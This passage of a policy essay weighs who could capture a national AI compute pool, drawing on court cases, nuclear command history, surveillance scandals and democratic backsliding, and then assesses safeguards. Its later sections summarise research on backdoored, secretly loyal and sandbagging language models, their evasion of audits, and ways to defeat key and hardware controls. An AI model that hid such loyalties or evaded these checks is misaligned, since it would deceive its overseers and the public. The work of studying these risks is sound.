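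Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). It could afford to keep litigating, and it listed on Nasdaq in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A smaller developer with one large government contract would probably have given in before a judge heard the case. In a national pool, the government might be every developer's largest customer and also control the chips they all use.

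### How fast a court can act

The courts took 55 days to decide the steel case. Anthropic waited nearly six months for a final ruling from Lin and nearly seven for one from the D.C. Circuit. By then, the Pentagon's 180 days for removing Claude had about run out. Lin's temporary order in March came within weeks, so courts can move quickly when a judge thinks the challenger is likely to win. The D.C. Circuit refused such an order in April, which shows how much the outcome depends on which judges hear the request and how readily they defer to the military.

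Courts can also reverse some seizures more easily than others. Sawyer could return the steel mills largely as he had found them. A judge could order officials to leave a data centre, but it would be very hard to prove that they had deleted every copy of the weights. If a pool is only months ahead of everyone else, a ruling that takes seven months could come after the lead has served its purpose.

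A short restriction can avoid court review, as happened when the government temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after officials learned of a possible way around its safeguards. Such an order may end before the two sides have filed their arguments. Judges can still hear the case if the government is likely to do the same thing again and each order would be too short to challenge, but a later ruling can't restore the days of access customers lost. If someone had sued over the Fable 5 restriction, a judge could have examined the government's undisclosed evidence in private.

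A brief halt to fix a dangerous flaw is one of the more defensible uses of emergency power, but a government's ability to act so quickly would be more worrying in the week before an election.

### Britain and the European Union

British ministers have a broader emergency power than any of these American statutes gives. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make regulations in a war, a terrorist attack or another emergency that threatens serious damage. The regulations can authorise the requisition or confiscation of property "with or without compensation", which would plainly cover a data centre and probably the weights stored in it.

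Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 sets much tighter deadlines than American law. Emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations can't amend the Human Rights Act, and courts can strike them down. No government has used these powers, even in the pandemic.

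Britain has a precedent similar to *Youngstown*. In 1916 the army took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London and later denied that it legally owed rent, claiming an ancient royal power to take property in wartime. The House of Lords ruled in 1920 that the government couldn't use that power to avoid a statute that provided for compensation. But Parliament can overrule the courts. In 1964 the Lords decided that the Burmah Oil company deserved compensation for installations that British forces had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. The next year Parliament passed a law cancelling the right to such compensation, even for past cases. A prime minister with a loyal majority could likewise deny compensation to the owners of a data centre, whereas an American president would need a constitutional amendment.

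The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 has a narrower purpose. If a severe shortage threatens critical sectors, the member states can declare a crisis on a proposal from the European Commission. The Commission can then demand information from chip companies, buy chips on behalf of several countries, and order certain factories, mainly ones that received special status or public support under the act, to prioritise particular products. These powers cover only the supply of new chips, so the Commission couldn't make a cloud company hand over chips already running in its data centres. A European government that wanted those would have to use its own national law.

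## How legislatures, officials, soldiers and voters restrain leaders

Courts can take months to rule, so other people may have to restrain a leader in the meantime. Legislators can investigate and withhold funding, officials and soldiers can refuse to carry out orders, and voters can elect someone else. These checks depend on information about what the leader is doing, time to respond, control of money the leader needs, or people willing to refuse. The American government has run powerful, secret programmes since the 1940s, often with one of these conditions missing.

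### How one person came to control nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created something close to a national pool for nuclear technology. It made the government the only legal owner of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can power a bomb, and moved the weapons programme from the army to a commission of five civilians. Congress set up a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the commission. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

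The committee knew far more about secret work than Congress usually does, but it had no vote on using the weapons. Its members became some of the programme's strongest supporters and pressed for the hydrogen bomb. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

Presidential control of the atomic bomb began as a restraint on the army. Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons* that army leaders drafted and issued the order for Hiroshima, while President Truman mostly let existing plans go ahead. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The army's chief of staff wrote back that nobody was to use it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman had told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

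In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the defence secretary wanted the armed forces to have custody of atomic bombs. President Truman refused because he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Two months later the National Security Council adopted a policy that left the decision to the president. According to Knight-Boyle, the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike still rests largely on policy and tradition, with legal support from the president's role as commander-in-chief.

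The 1946 act also let the president order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces, which held most of them by the end of the 1950s. By then the main worry was a surprise Soviet attack, which gave presidents a new reason to decide alone. Truman had adopted that rule to prevent nuclear attacks, but it now helps a president order one quickly. A president who learns of incoming missiles today would have less than ten minutes to choose a response, and NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* notes that the launch procedures emphasise speed for this reason.

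Presidents also changed the rules in secret. Starting in 1956, Eisenhower let some commanders use nuclear weapons without asking him first. Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared while the United States was under attack. In 1998, the National Security Archive, a private research institute, published what it called the first documented evidence of such advance permission, 42 years after Eisenhower first gave it.

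Britain's experience is a warning for supporters of a shared pool, because hosting American atomic weapons didn't give Britain a reliable veto over their use. In 1943 the United States and Britain agreed that neither would use atomic weapons against another country without the other's consent, but the 1946 act ended the agreement. In 1950, with American bombers and bomb parts arriving at British bases, Prime Minister Clement Attlee asked for a written promise of consultation, and Truman refused. Britain got a formal agreement on joint decisions in 1958, but only as far as "circumstances at the time" allowed.

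The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the atomic bomb changed the American constitution without an amendment. The Manhattan Project made secrecy normal, and a president who might have to start a nuclear war at any minute came to seem like a commander in peacetime too. Congress then deferred to presidents on other wars and secret operations. Elaine Scarry focuses more on consent in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). The constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and before 1945 a leader also had to persuade many people to fight. She considers nuclear weapons incompatible with democracy because they let a president kill millions of people without either kind of consent.

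In eight decades, no president has used nuclear weapons to seize power at home, which is fair evidence that a democracy can survive one person's control of a terrible weapon. That evidence applies less well to AI, because nuclear weapons are almost useless for ruling a country, while AI could help a leader win lawsuits, read opponents' messages and run a tax office. It also doesn't answer Wills, who was describing how secrecy and deference spread, not predicting a coup.

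Congress could have taken back some control by passing bills that members introduced in September 2016 and have reintroduced since, but it has never passed one. The bills, which the Congressional Research Service later analysed, would stop a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Gibbons points out that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to make the decision.

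### When soldiers refuse

A president who wanted to launch nuclear weapons without a good reason would have to get past a few senior officers. American soldiers must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. Robert Kehler, a former commander of US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officers would ask questions if a launch order came without warning of an attack. He thought it implausible that they would carry out an illegal order, but couldn't rule it out.

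Refusal becomes much less effective once the order leaves the command centre. The crews who launch land-based missiles don't know why the order was given, so they can't judge whether it is lawful. There are five crews in a squadron, and only two need to turn their keys to launch its missiles. If each crew independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing, the missiles would still launch 81 percent of the time:

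1 − (0.5^5 + 5 × 0.5^5) = 0.81.

This design allows retaliation even if a few crews are dead or disobey orders, but it makes it harder for conscientious crews to stop an unlawful attack.

Senior officials have twice tried to add a check on the president's power to launch nuclear weapons. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's erratic behaviour and told officers to consult him or the secretary of state if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, gave similar instructions near the end of Trump's first term. Neither man had the authority to block a launch, and the officers below them didn't have to comply. The Congressional Research Service explains that military leaders may advise the president but must then carry out his decision. A democracy also takes a risk if it relies on generals to overrule an elected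 leader whenever they distrust him.

Soldiers have more chance to refuse orders when a leader needs them on the streets. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders stalled or ignored orders to drag lawmakers out. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 members present voted unanimously to end martial law. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. If Yoon had sent machines that carried out his orders, the lawmakers might not have had time to vote.

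American soldiers have faced orders whose legality was less clear. In June 2025 Trump sent about 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 Marines to Los Angeles over the governor's objections, and he later sent troops to other cities. The soldiers mostly obeyed, but states and cities challenged the deployments in court. In September a federal judge ruled that the Los Angeles deployment had broken the law that limits the use of soldiers as police. In December the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the Guard in Chicago while that case continued.

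The same soldiers might not help a president stay in office illegally. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law, and that Trump had met some resistance when he wanted the military's help against protesters. But a leader who weakens democracy step by step may never need to ask for anything as shocking as an attack on Congress. Soldiers told to guard a federal building may think the order is lawful, even if the president's reason for it isn't.

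In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress released a video reminding soldiers that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump accused them of seditious behaviour "punishable by death". Soldiers who are unsure whether an order is legal now have reason to worry about what will happen if they ask.

### Surveillance that stayed secret for years

Surveillance resembles a compute pool more closely than nuclear weapons do, because a leader can use it at home, in secret and with few helpers. The Church Committee, a Senate committee led by Frank Church, investigated American intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. It found that the CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters and that the FBI had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The FBI had tried to disrupt civil rights and antiwar groups under a programme called COINTELPRO, and had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he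 took as encouragement to kill himself.

Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which generally required the government to get a warrant from a secret court to wiretap people in the United States for foreign intelligence. Both chambers also set up permanent committees to oversee the intelligence agencies.

After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush let the National Security Agency (NSA) listen to some of Americans' international calls without these warrants. The agency also began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, but not the content of the calls. *USA Today* described the collection of phone records in 2006, and the secret court approved the collection that year. The public saw the court's order only in June 2013, after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave it to journalists.

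| Programme | Began | Became public | Years hidden | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and its predecessors copying telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | 30 | Journalists and the Church Committee |
| CIA opening mail | 1953 | 1974 | 21 | A journalist, then official inquiries |
| FBI disrupting political groups | 1956 | 1971 | 15 | Burglars who stole FBI files |
| NSA wiretaps without warrants | 2001 | 2005 | 4 | Officials who spoke to journalists |
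| NSA collecting phone records | 2001 | 2006 in part, 2013 in full | 5 to 12 | Journalists, then Snowden |

Three of these programmes stayed secret for at least 15 years. The list leaves out programmes that nobody has discovered, so it may understate how long secrecy usually lasts. A government with a head start of about 11 months in AI could use it up long before anyone found out what the government was doing.

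Legislators often learned of these abuses from outsiders, and even those who knew couldn't always tell the public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the phone records, asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. The director answered, "No, sir." Wyden couldn't correct him without revealing classified information. If only a few legislators can see how a compute pool is used, they too may be unable to tell the public what they know.

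Private companies also did little to stop the surveillance. The telephone company Qwest reportedly refused to hand over its customers' records, but its larger competitors supplied theirs. In 2008 Congress gave companies that had helped with the wiretaps immunity from lawsuits. Having several companies therefore makes it possible for some to refuse, but doesn't guarantee that enough will.

Disclosure led to reform. The government stopped collecting phone records in bulk in November 2015, 29 months after Snowden's revelations. None of the programmes in the table allowed a president to avoid an election. They show that a democracy can survive long periods of secret abuse, though the abuse harmed the people whose letters the CIA opened or whose groups the FBI disrupted.

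### Inspectors and officials

Inspectors general could find abuse sooner because they work inside government agencies and can demand their records. Congress created the first group in 1978. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved all four applications. An inspector general with access to the usage records of a government compute pool might notice that officials were using it to spy on an opposition party.

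However, the president can dismiss most inspectors general, and the law can only delay this. On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, Trump dismissed the inspectors general of about 17 agencies without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. Eight months later, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors, partly because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

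Officials can refuse an order or resign. In October 1973 Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it, but the next official in line carried out the order. The two departures caused a public outcry that damaged Nixon.

A leader who can keep looking for a willing official will usually find one. If each of ten officials independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one will agree is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. If the leader needed all ten to agree, the chance would be one in ten billion. Officials' consciences therefore protect much better when the leader can't choose whom to ask.

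Officials can also resist a president more easily when he can't dismiss them. After the 2020 election, Trump pressed Georgia's secretary of state, a fellow Republican, to "find" enough votes for him to win the state. The secretary refused, and Trump couldn't dismiss him because Georgia's voters had elected him. Federal employees have less protection. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 300,000 left the government in 2025. It also reports that 40 percent of the country's election officials have left since 2020, so many of those who resisted pressure then won't be there next time.

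### How elected leaders dismantle checks

Nancy Bermeo, in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), finds that executive aggrandisement, in which elected leaders weaken these checks, has become more common, while classic military coups have become rarer. These leaders often use elections, referendums, friendly courts and loyal legislatures to make their changes lawful. Because each step may look minor or legal, opponents often don't know when to act.

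Milan Svolik calls the result an incumbent takeover, in which an elected leader ends democracy from within. In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2015), he finds that democracies become much safer from military coups as they age, but age protects them much less from incumbent takeovers. The long survival of American democracy is therefore better evidence that generals will not stage a coup than that a president will not misuse a pool of AI compute.

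Voters don't reliably stop such leaders either. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Svolik asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions. People who disagreed strongly with the other party's policies were especially unlikely to abandon their own party's candidate over such a position. Graham and Svolik estimate that only about 3.5 percent of voters would realistically do so, which could change the result only in a close election.

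The best-known data on these trends come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that measures democracy in 179 countries. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties, the rule of law and limits on the executive. V-Dem typically asks at least five experts to rate each aspect of a country's political system that requires judgement. The American score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, about three times the next largest fall that year. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 show a larger drop from the year before.

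According to Nord and colleagues, Congress's limits on the president fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61 on a separate scale. They call this a loss of one-third, although their figures give 29 percent. The courts' limits fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. They note that Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025 while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them on minor matters. They also say a similar decline in the overall index took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey.

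Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticise parts of the report in a commentary published with it. They trust the data but think the report exaggerates the worldwide decline of democracy. They object to its "inflated language", its lack of attention to uncertainty, and its arbitrary cut-offs between regime types. Andrew Little and Anne Meng made a more basic objection in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They found little evidence of a global decline in more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic.

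These criticisms weaken claims about the whole world more than they weaken the American figures. V-Dem's uncertainty range for the United States in 2025 was 0.51 to 0.62, well below the previous year's estimate of 0.75. The dismissals, executive orders and troop deployments are also on the public record. Still, experts who dislike Trump might judge these events more harshly than others would, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

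The drop in Congress's score also shows that formal powers aren't enough. Congress could still hold hearings, demand documents and write budgets in 2025, but the Republicans who controlled it rarely used these powers against a president from their own party. The next Congress could therefore restore some of the lost oversight quickly without passing new laws.

### Control of money

Congress can restrain a central pool of AI compute by refusing to pay for it, but presidents can find money elsewhere. Most members of Congress voted for the Manhattan Project's roughly $2 billion without knowing what it was for, because officials hid the money in larger military budgets. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the Trump administration paid soldiers with money meant for military research and accepted $130 million from a private donor.

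At $2 an hour per chip, the donation would pay for a million H100s for less than three days, so a president couldn't easily hide a pool of that size in the budget or run it on gifts. But chip owners might provide capacity free in return for contracts or favourable regulation, and selling some of the pool's computing time could cover part of its costs. Congress would have to ban these arrangements too if it wanted to control the pool through its budget.

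A legislature's control of spending is also more useful for stopping a programme than for protecting one. Nord and colleagues report that the administration has repeatedly cancelled or redirected spending that Congress had approved, despite a 1974 law against doing so. If Congress funded a separate body to inspect the compute pool, a president might try to withhold its budget.

### The November 2026 elections

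The midterm elections tested whether voters could still restrain President Trump, who had overcome many other checks. Before the vote, Republicans redrew electoral districts in several states to help keep the House. KIOS's *Takeaways from the latest special election* (2025) reported that Trump hoped a new map in Texas would bring five extra seats, and that the Supreme Court let the state use it. Democrats redrew California's map in response. The Justice Department asked nearly every state for its voter records and sued 24 that refused, according to Nord and colleagues.

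Democrats won both chambers of Congress anyway, including at least three of the districts that Florida Republicans had redrawn, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Trump had warned of mass voting by noncitizens and filed lawsuits in Alaska and California, but he said on election night that he would accept the results, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. State and local officials run American elections, which makes it harder for a president to control the outcome with a single order.

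The result is good evidence that voters could still punish the ruling party, but weaker evidence that they were defending checks and balances. NPR reports that the campaign was mainly about the cost of living and perceived corruption, and AP also cites the Iran war. If prices had been falling, a president who had done the same things to Congress and the inspectors general might have kept his majorities. Voters also can't punish a leader for secret uses of a compute pool.

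Elections also restrain leaders slowly. According to Hindustan Times' *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority* (2026), the new House takes over on 3 January 2027. That is more than 23 months after Trump's inauguration. NPR quotes Robert Garcia, the likely chair of the House Oversight Committee, telling the administration to "LAWYER UP". But investigators still have to find the right documents, and the administration can challenge their demands in court.

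Nord and colleagues report that about 70 percent of recent episodes in which countries became more autocratic later reversed, often around the end of the first electoral cycle. But some recoveries are fragile. Zambia restored its democracy after its 2021 election, but by 2025 V-Dem classified it as an autocracy again. Poland's new government has found some of its predecessor's changes hard to undo. A central pool of AI compute could make recovery harder if the outgoing government had used it to place loyal AI systems in agencies that its successor depended on.

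### Presidents and prime ministers

Parliamentary systems can remove a leader much faster than presidential ones. Liz Truss announced her resignation as British prime minister in October 2022, 44 days after taking office, because she had lost the support of her own party's members of parliament. In February 2021, after Donald Trump had left office, 57 of 100 US senators voted to convict him in his second impeachment trial, ten short of the two-thirds needed.

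Juan Linz argued in *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990) that presidential systems are prone to deadlock because the president and the legislature can both claim to speak for the voters, and neither can easily remove the other. Presidential democracies have failed more often than parliamentary ones. But José Antonio Cheibub argues in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007) that much of the difference arose because many countries adopted presidential systems after military rule, and their armies remained a threat.

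A parliamentary system can give a leader with a loyal majority more power than an American president has. In Hungary's 2010 election, Orbán's party won about 53 percent of the vote but 68 percent of the seats, enough to change the constitution by itself, and it adopted a new one within a year. By V-Dem's measures, Turkey's Erdoğan and India's Narendra Modi also began weakening democratic checks while they were prime ministers. A prime minister who wanted to misuse a central pool of compute could ask a loyal parliament to change the law to allow it.

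A president can face a separately elected legislature controlled by the opposition, as Yoon did in South Korea and Trump will from January. Such a legislature has its own reasons to investigate the pool, but it may be unable to remove the president quickly. In a parliamentary system, the leader's own party can remove the leader within days, but it may not want to while the leader is popular or can prevent its members from standing for re-election.

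Coalition governments add another check because a smaller party can leave and bring down the government. Germany, which usually has coalition governments, also requires parliament to approve sending armed forces abroad on operations that may involve combat. In an emergency, the government can send them first, but it must seek approval without delay and bring them home if parliament refuses. A similar rule for a central pool of AI compute would let officials respond to an attack within minutes but make them explain their actions to legislators soon afterwards.

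## Whether a pool can be built that no leader can capture

Germany's parliament can bring troops home because ministers and soldiers accept its authority, but people designing a compute pool have to plan for a leader who accepts no one's authority. They have proposed limits on what the pool may do, locks that several people must open together, AI that refuses illegal orders, and records that outsiders can read. The value of each safeguard depends on who could remove it, how quickly, and whether anyone would notice in time to object.

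### A project that only trains models

One proposal would limit a central project almost entirely to pre-training frontier models and testing them for catastrophic dangers. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns general abilities from enormous amounts of data. More than five private companies would adapt the models, build products and sell access. Western companies couldn't race each other to train bigger models, because only the project could increase the compute used for pre-training. The project itself couldn't charge monopoly prices or use its AI to sway public opinion.

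A project that only trained models, and left companies to sell them, would answer much of the worry about access. A newspaper or an opposition party could buy AI from whichever company treated it best, and the companies would complain loudly if new models stopped arriving. The companies would also need their own chips to serve customers. If developers divide their chips about evenly between customers and research, as OpenAI did in 2025, a training-only project would control roughly half as much compute as a full pool.

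But the limit is hard to enforce. The project would need AI agents for its research and safety tests, so it would have to turn raw models into working systems before any company received them. Chips that train a model can also run one. On the earlier assumptions about a million chips, the project's managers could pause a training run on Friday evening and have 20 million agents working for them over the weekend. The companies would see only that the next model was a few days late, which could have many innocent causes. To enforce the limit, someone outside the project would have to see what the chips were doing.

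Selling through many companies also might not remove a loyalty hidden in the original model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites earlier research in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, survived safety training. If five companies adapted the same compromised model, each company's version might keep the same hidden loyalty.

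### Several people with keys

Multi-party authorisation would stop the managers from reassigning the chips on their own, because several independent bodies would have to approve each large use. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends it for deploying a new model, along with an independent check that the deployed model is the one that was approved. In a national pool, the keyholders might be a judge, an auditor, one leader from each party in Congress and the head of the project.

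Suppose that any three of five keyholders can approve a job, and that a leader has an independent 10 percent chance of capturing each of them through loyalty, bribes or threats. The chance of capturing at least three is

10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 = 0.0086, or about 0.9 percent.

If the leader appoints all five keyholders and they act together, the chance goes back to 10 percent. Even a 30 percent chance that they act as a bloc raises the overall risk to 3.6 percent (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.86), about four times the 0.86 percent for independent keyholders. How keyholders get and keep their jobs therefore matters at least as much as how many there are.

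More keys also make the pool harder to use in a real emergency. In the table, each keyholder is assumed to have an independent 20 percent chance of being unreachable or unconvinced when a legitimate request arrives.

| Keys needed | Chance that a leader captures enough keyholders | Chance that a legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
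| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring approval from three of five keyholders makes the pool harder to capture than relying on a single keyholder, and it blocks fewer legitimate requests. Requiring all five makes capture almost impossible, but it would block two out of three legitimate requests and let one captured keyholder stop the country from defending itself. For urgent jobs, the law could let one keyholder start work on a few percent of the chips, as long as two others approved it within a day. A leader who captured one keyholder could then abuse only those chips, and only for a day.

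If the keys exist only in law, a president can dismiss the keyholders or order technicians to go ahead without them. People would notice, but that might not help, as the inspectors general found when Trump dismissed them.

### Locks in the chips

A key is harder to take away if the chips themselves check it. A dismissed judge would still hold a working key, and revoking it could require the other keyholders' signatures.

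*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a lock could work. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would handle everything going in or out. The guarantee processor could confirm a claim about the work, such as a limit on the compute used to train a model, without revealing the technical details. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a very large training run that lacked the right signatures. If anyone tried to break into the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

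Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest requiring every member of a small group of major states to sign any change to the rules. Their proposal is meant for agreements between rival powers, but the same design could accept keys from a court, a legislature and an audit office in one country.

To break these locks, a leader would have to defeat the enclosures on thousands of chips or replace the chips with unlocked ones. Either would probably take months and involve many engineers, and chip suppliers would see the orders for replacements. The international version also relies on rival countries' intelligence agencies to look for cheating. Within one country, the agencies doing this might work for the leader they needed to investigate.

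A leader could also tamper with chips before installation. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one in every thousand finished devices in depth. If a factory slipped 1,000 compromised devices into its output, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). With only one compromised device, the chance would be 0.1 percent, and one may be enough to get a powerful model out of the system. The leader would still need many unlocked chips to run that model at scale.

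The design itself might contain a hidden weakness. Some people suspect that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a government could do the same to the locks on its own pool. Aarne and Petrie propose sending everything through two guarantee processors from makers who distrust each other, and locking the device if the processors' outputs differ. They suggest this might raise the cost of security from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent.

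Even a perfect lock would not show the keyholders what a job is for. Petrie and colleagues point out that a search for flaws in a computer system may look the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. The keyholders would have to judge the purpose, and a leader could lie to them about it.

If every chip needed a government licence to run, officials could also use the locks to switch off a critic's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several authorities should be enough to keep a chip running, so that all of them would have to agree to cut anyone off. Small clusters could run whatever their owners liked without permission.

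None of this was ready in April 2025, when Petrie and colleagues wrote that very strong physical security and sophisticated checks "could take several years". The closest existing technology was confidential computing, which encrypts data inside a chip and lets others verify some facts about how the chip is set up. It didn't yet cover jobs running on several graphics chips at once, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Nobody had written a standard for tamper protection on AI chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares approaches ranging from software changes to custom hardware, which involve a trade-off between security and speed of deployment.

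Petrie and colleagues also hoped that the Biden administration's last export rule would create demand for secure chips, but the Trump administration soon opposed it. A government that pooled existing chips in the next year or two would probably have to rely on seals, cameras and simple sensors. These could show outsiders that someone had tampered with a chip, but they would do little to stop the government guarding the building.

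### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In the 2025 paper "Law-Following AI", O'Keefe and other legal scholars argued for training AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as a soldier should. Forethought wants developers to write such a rule into government contracts and the documents that describe how their models should behave, and to have several independent groups try to get around it. It also wants AI systems that do research to refuse to build hidden loyalties into other models.

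But further training can undo earlier training. In one of Lamerton and Roger's experiments, fewer than 900 examples were enough to train a small model to declare its love for a chosen politician whenever a particular phrase appeared. Training a frontier model to disregard the law might take much more work, but someone with the weights and enough chips could probably do it within weeks.

Outsiders would notice that a model had been replaced only if they could check which one was running. A computer can calculate a short code, or fingerprint, from a model's weights, and the code changes if anyone alters them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the fingerprint of the model in use with that of the approved one, ideally through a channel that the hardware protects. Without further safeguards, a few engineers could still switch overnight from a law-following model to one that obeys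 the leader. If installing a new model also required three of five keys, the leader would first have to win over the keyholders.

Law-following AI would also do little against a leader who changed the law first. In Hungary, it would have followed Orbán's new constitution. It would help most against a sudden, plainly illegal order, such as one to clear a parliament by force. If it were unclear whose orders were lawful, the AI might have to wait for a court to decide. Waiting might prevent a coup, but it could also leave an army unable to respond to an attack.

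### Searching for hidden loyalties

A secretly loyal model would pass the fingerprint check if it was already loyal when the keyholders approved it. Auditors would have to detect the loyalty before approval, and researchers have begun to test whether auditors can do this.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and then to conceal this. They asked four teams of auditors, with different kinds of access to the model, to find the objective without being told what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. Lamerton and Roger add that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions, but that tools for reading its internal activity could reveal the objective. In another experiment described in *AuditBench*, sending prompts and reading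 the answers wasn't enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues then tested auditing on a larger scale. They gave each of 56 versions of a Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to confess. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58 percent with the best extra tool, which generated varied texts for the model to continue.

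These figures cover all 14 behaviours, and some, such as constant flattery, were much easier to spot than a political loyalty would be. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. The average rate across all the tools was 51 percent on the easiest group of models and 22 percent on the hardest. However, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger auditor might find more.

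Lamerton and Roger tested whether auditors could detect secret loyalties. They trained three small models to encourage people with extreme political views to commit violence or sabotage that would help a particular politician, and to behave normally with everyone else. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations that should have triggered it, and in at most 2.5 percent of similar ones that shouldn't have. Auditors who could only prompt the models tried five fixed methods. They found nothing unless they knew which politician the models favoured, even when they knew what kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. When they knew the politician, the best method worked in 17 percent of attempts.

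Repeated audits could still expose a hidden loyalty. Models that had not been trained to have one never produced a false hit after people had checked the results, so one success would be strong evidence. If each attempt independently had a 10 percent chance of exposing the loyalty, 30 attempts would expose it 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). But on models whose training data contained a smaller share of planted examples, no fixed method succeeded in more than about 3 percent of attempts. Auditors of a national pool would know whom to suspect, starting with the president and the head of the project. Without a suspect, testing every combination of 100 possible beneficiaries and 100 possible triggers 20 times would take 200,000 audits.

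Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI system rate 100 random conversations from each set of training data for how worrying they were. When 12.5 percent of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were planted. When about 3 percent was planted, one of the three with the worst rating was. These samples are tiny, but finding even one planted conversation could start an investigation.

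A skilled insider could probably hide the evidence better. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI system failed to filter out the planted data even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. The head of a project might also control the records that auditors need.

Banerjee and Aarne expect auditors to find more if they can inspect a model's weights and internal activity. Lamerton and Roger didn't test this. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, tools that read internal activity did worse than the best tools that only sent prompts. Auditors should have both kinds of access, but an audit that found nothing would still be weak evidence that a frontier model had no hidden loyalty.

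### More than one supplier

Because an audit can miss a hidden loyalty, Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the government buy AI from several developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and have officials use one company's models to check another's. If each of two suppliers had an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that both were would be only 1 percent. Even if both were, their models would probably be loyal to different people, and so be less likely to cover for each other.

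The models in a pool can check one another reliably only if they have separate origins. Researchers have found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that looks harmless, but only if both come from the same base model. If five companies all adapted the central project's model, their versions would therefore be poor checks on one another. A government has to choose between a single pre-training project and suppliers that train their models independently. It could keep some older or foreign models as checkers, but those might not be good enough to catch a newer model's misbehavior.

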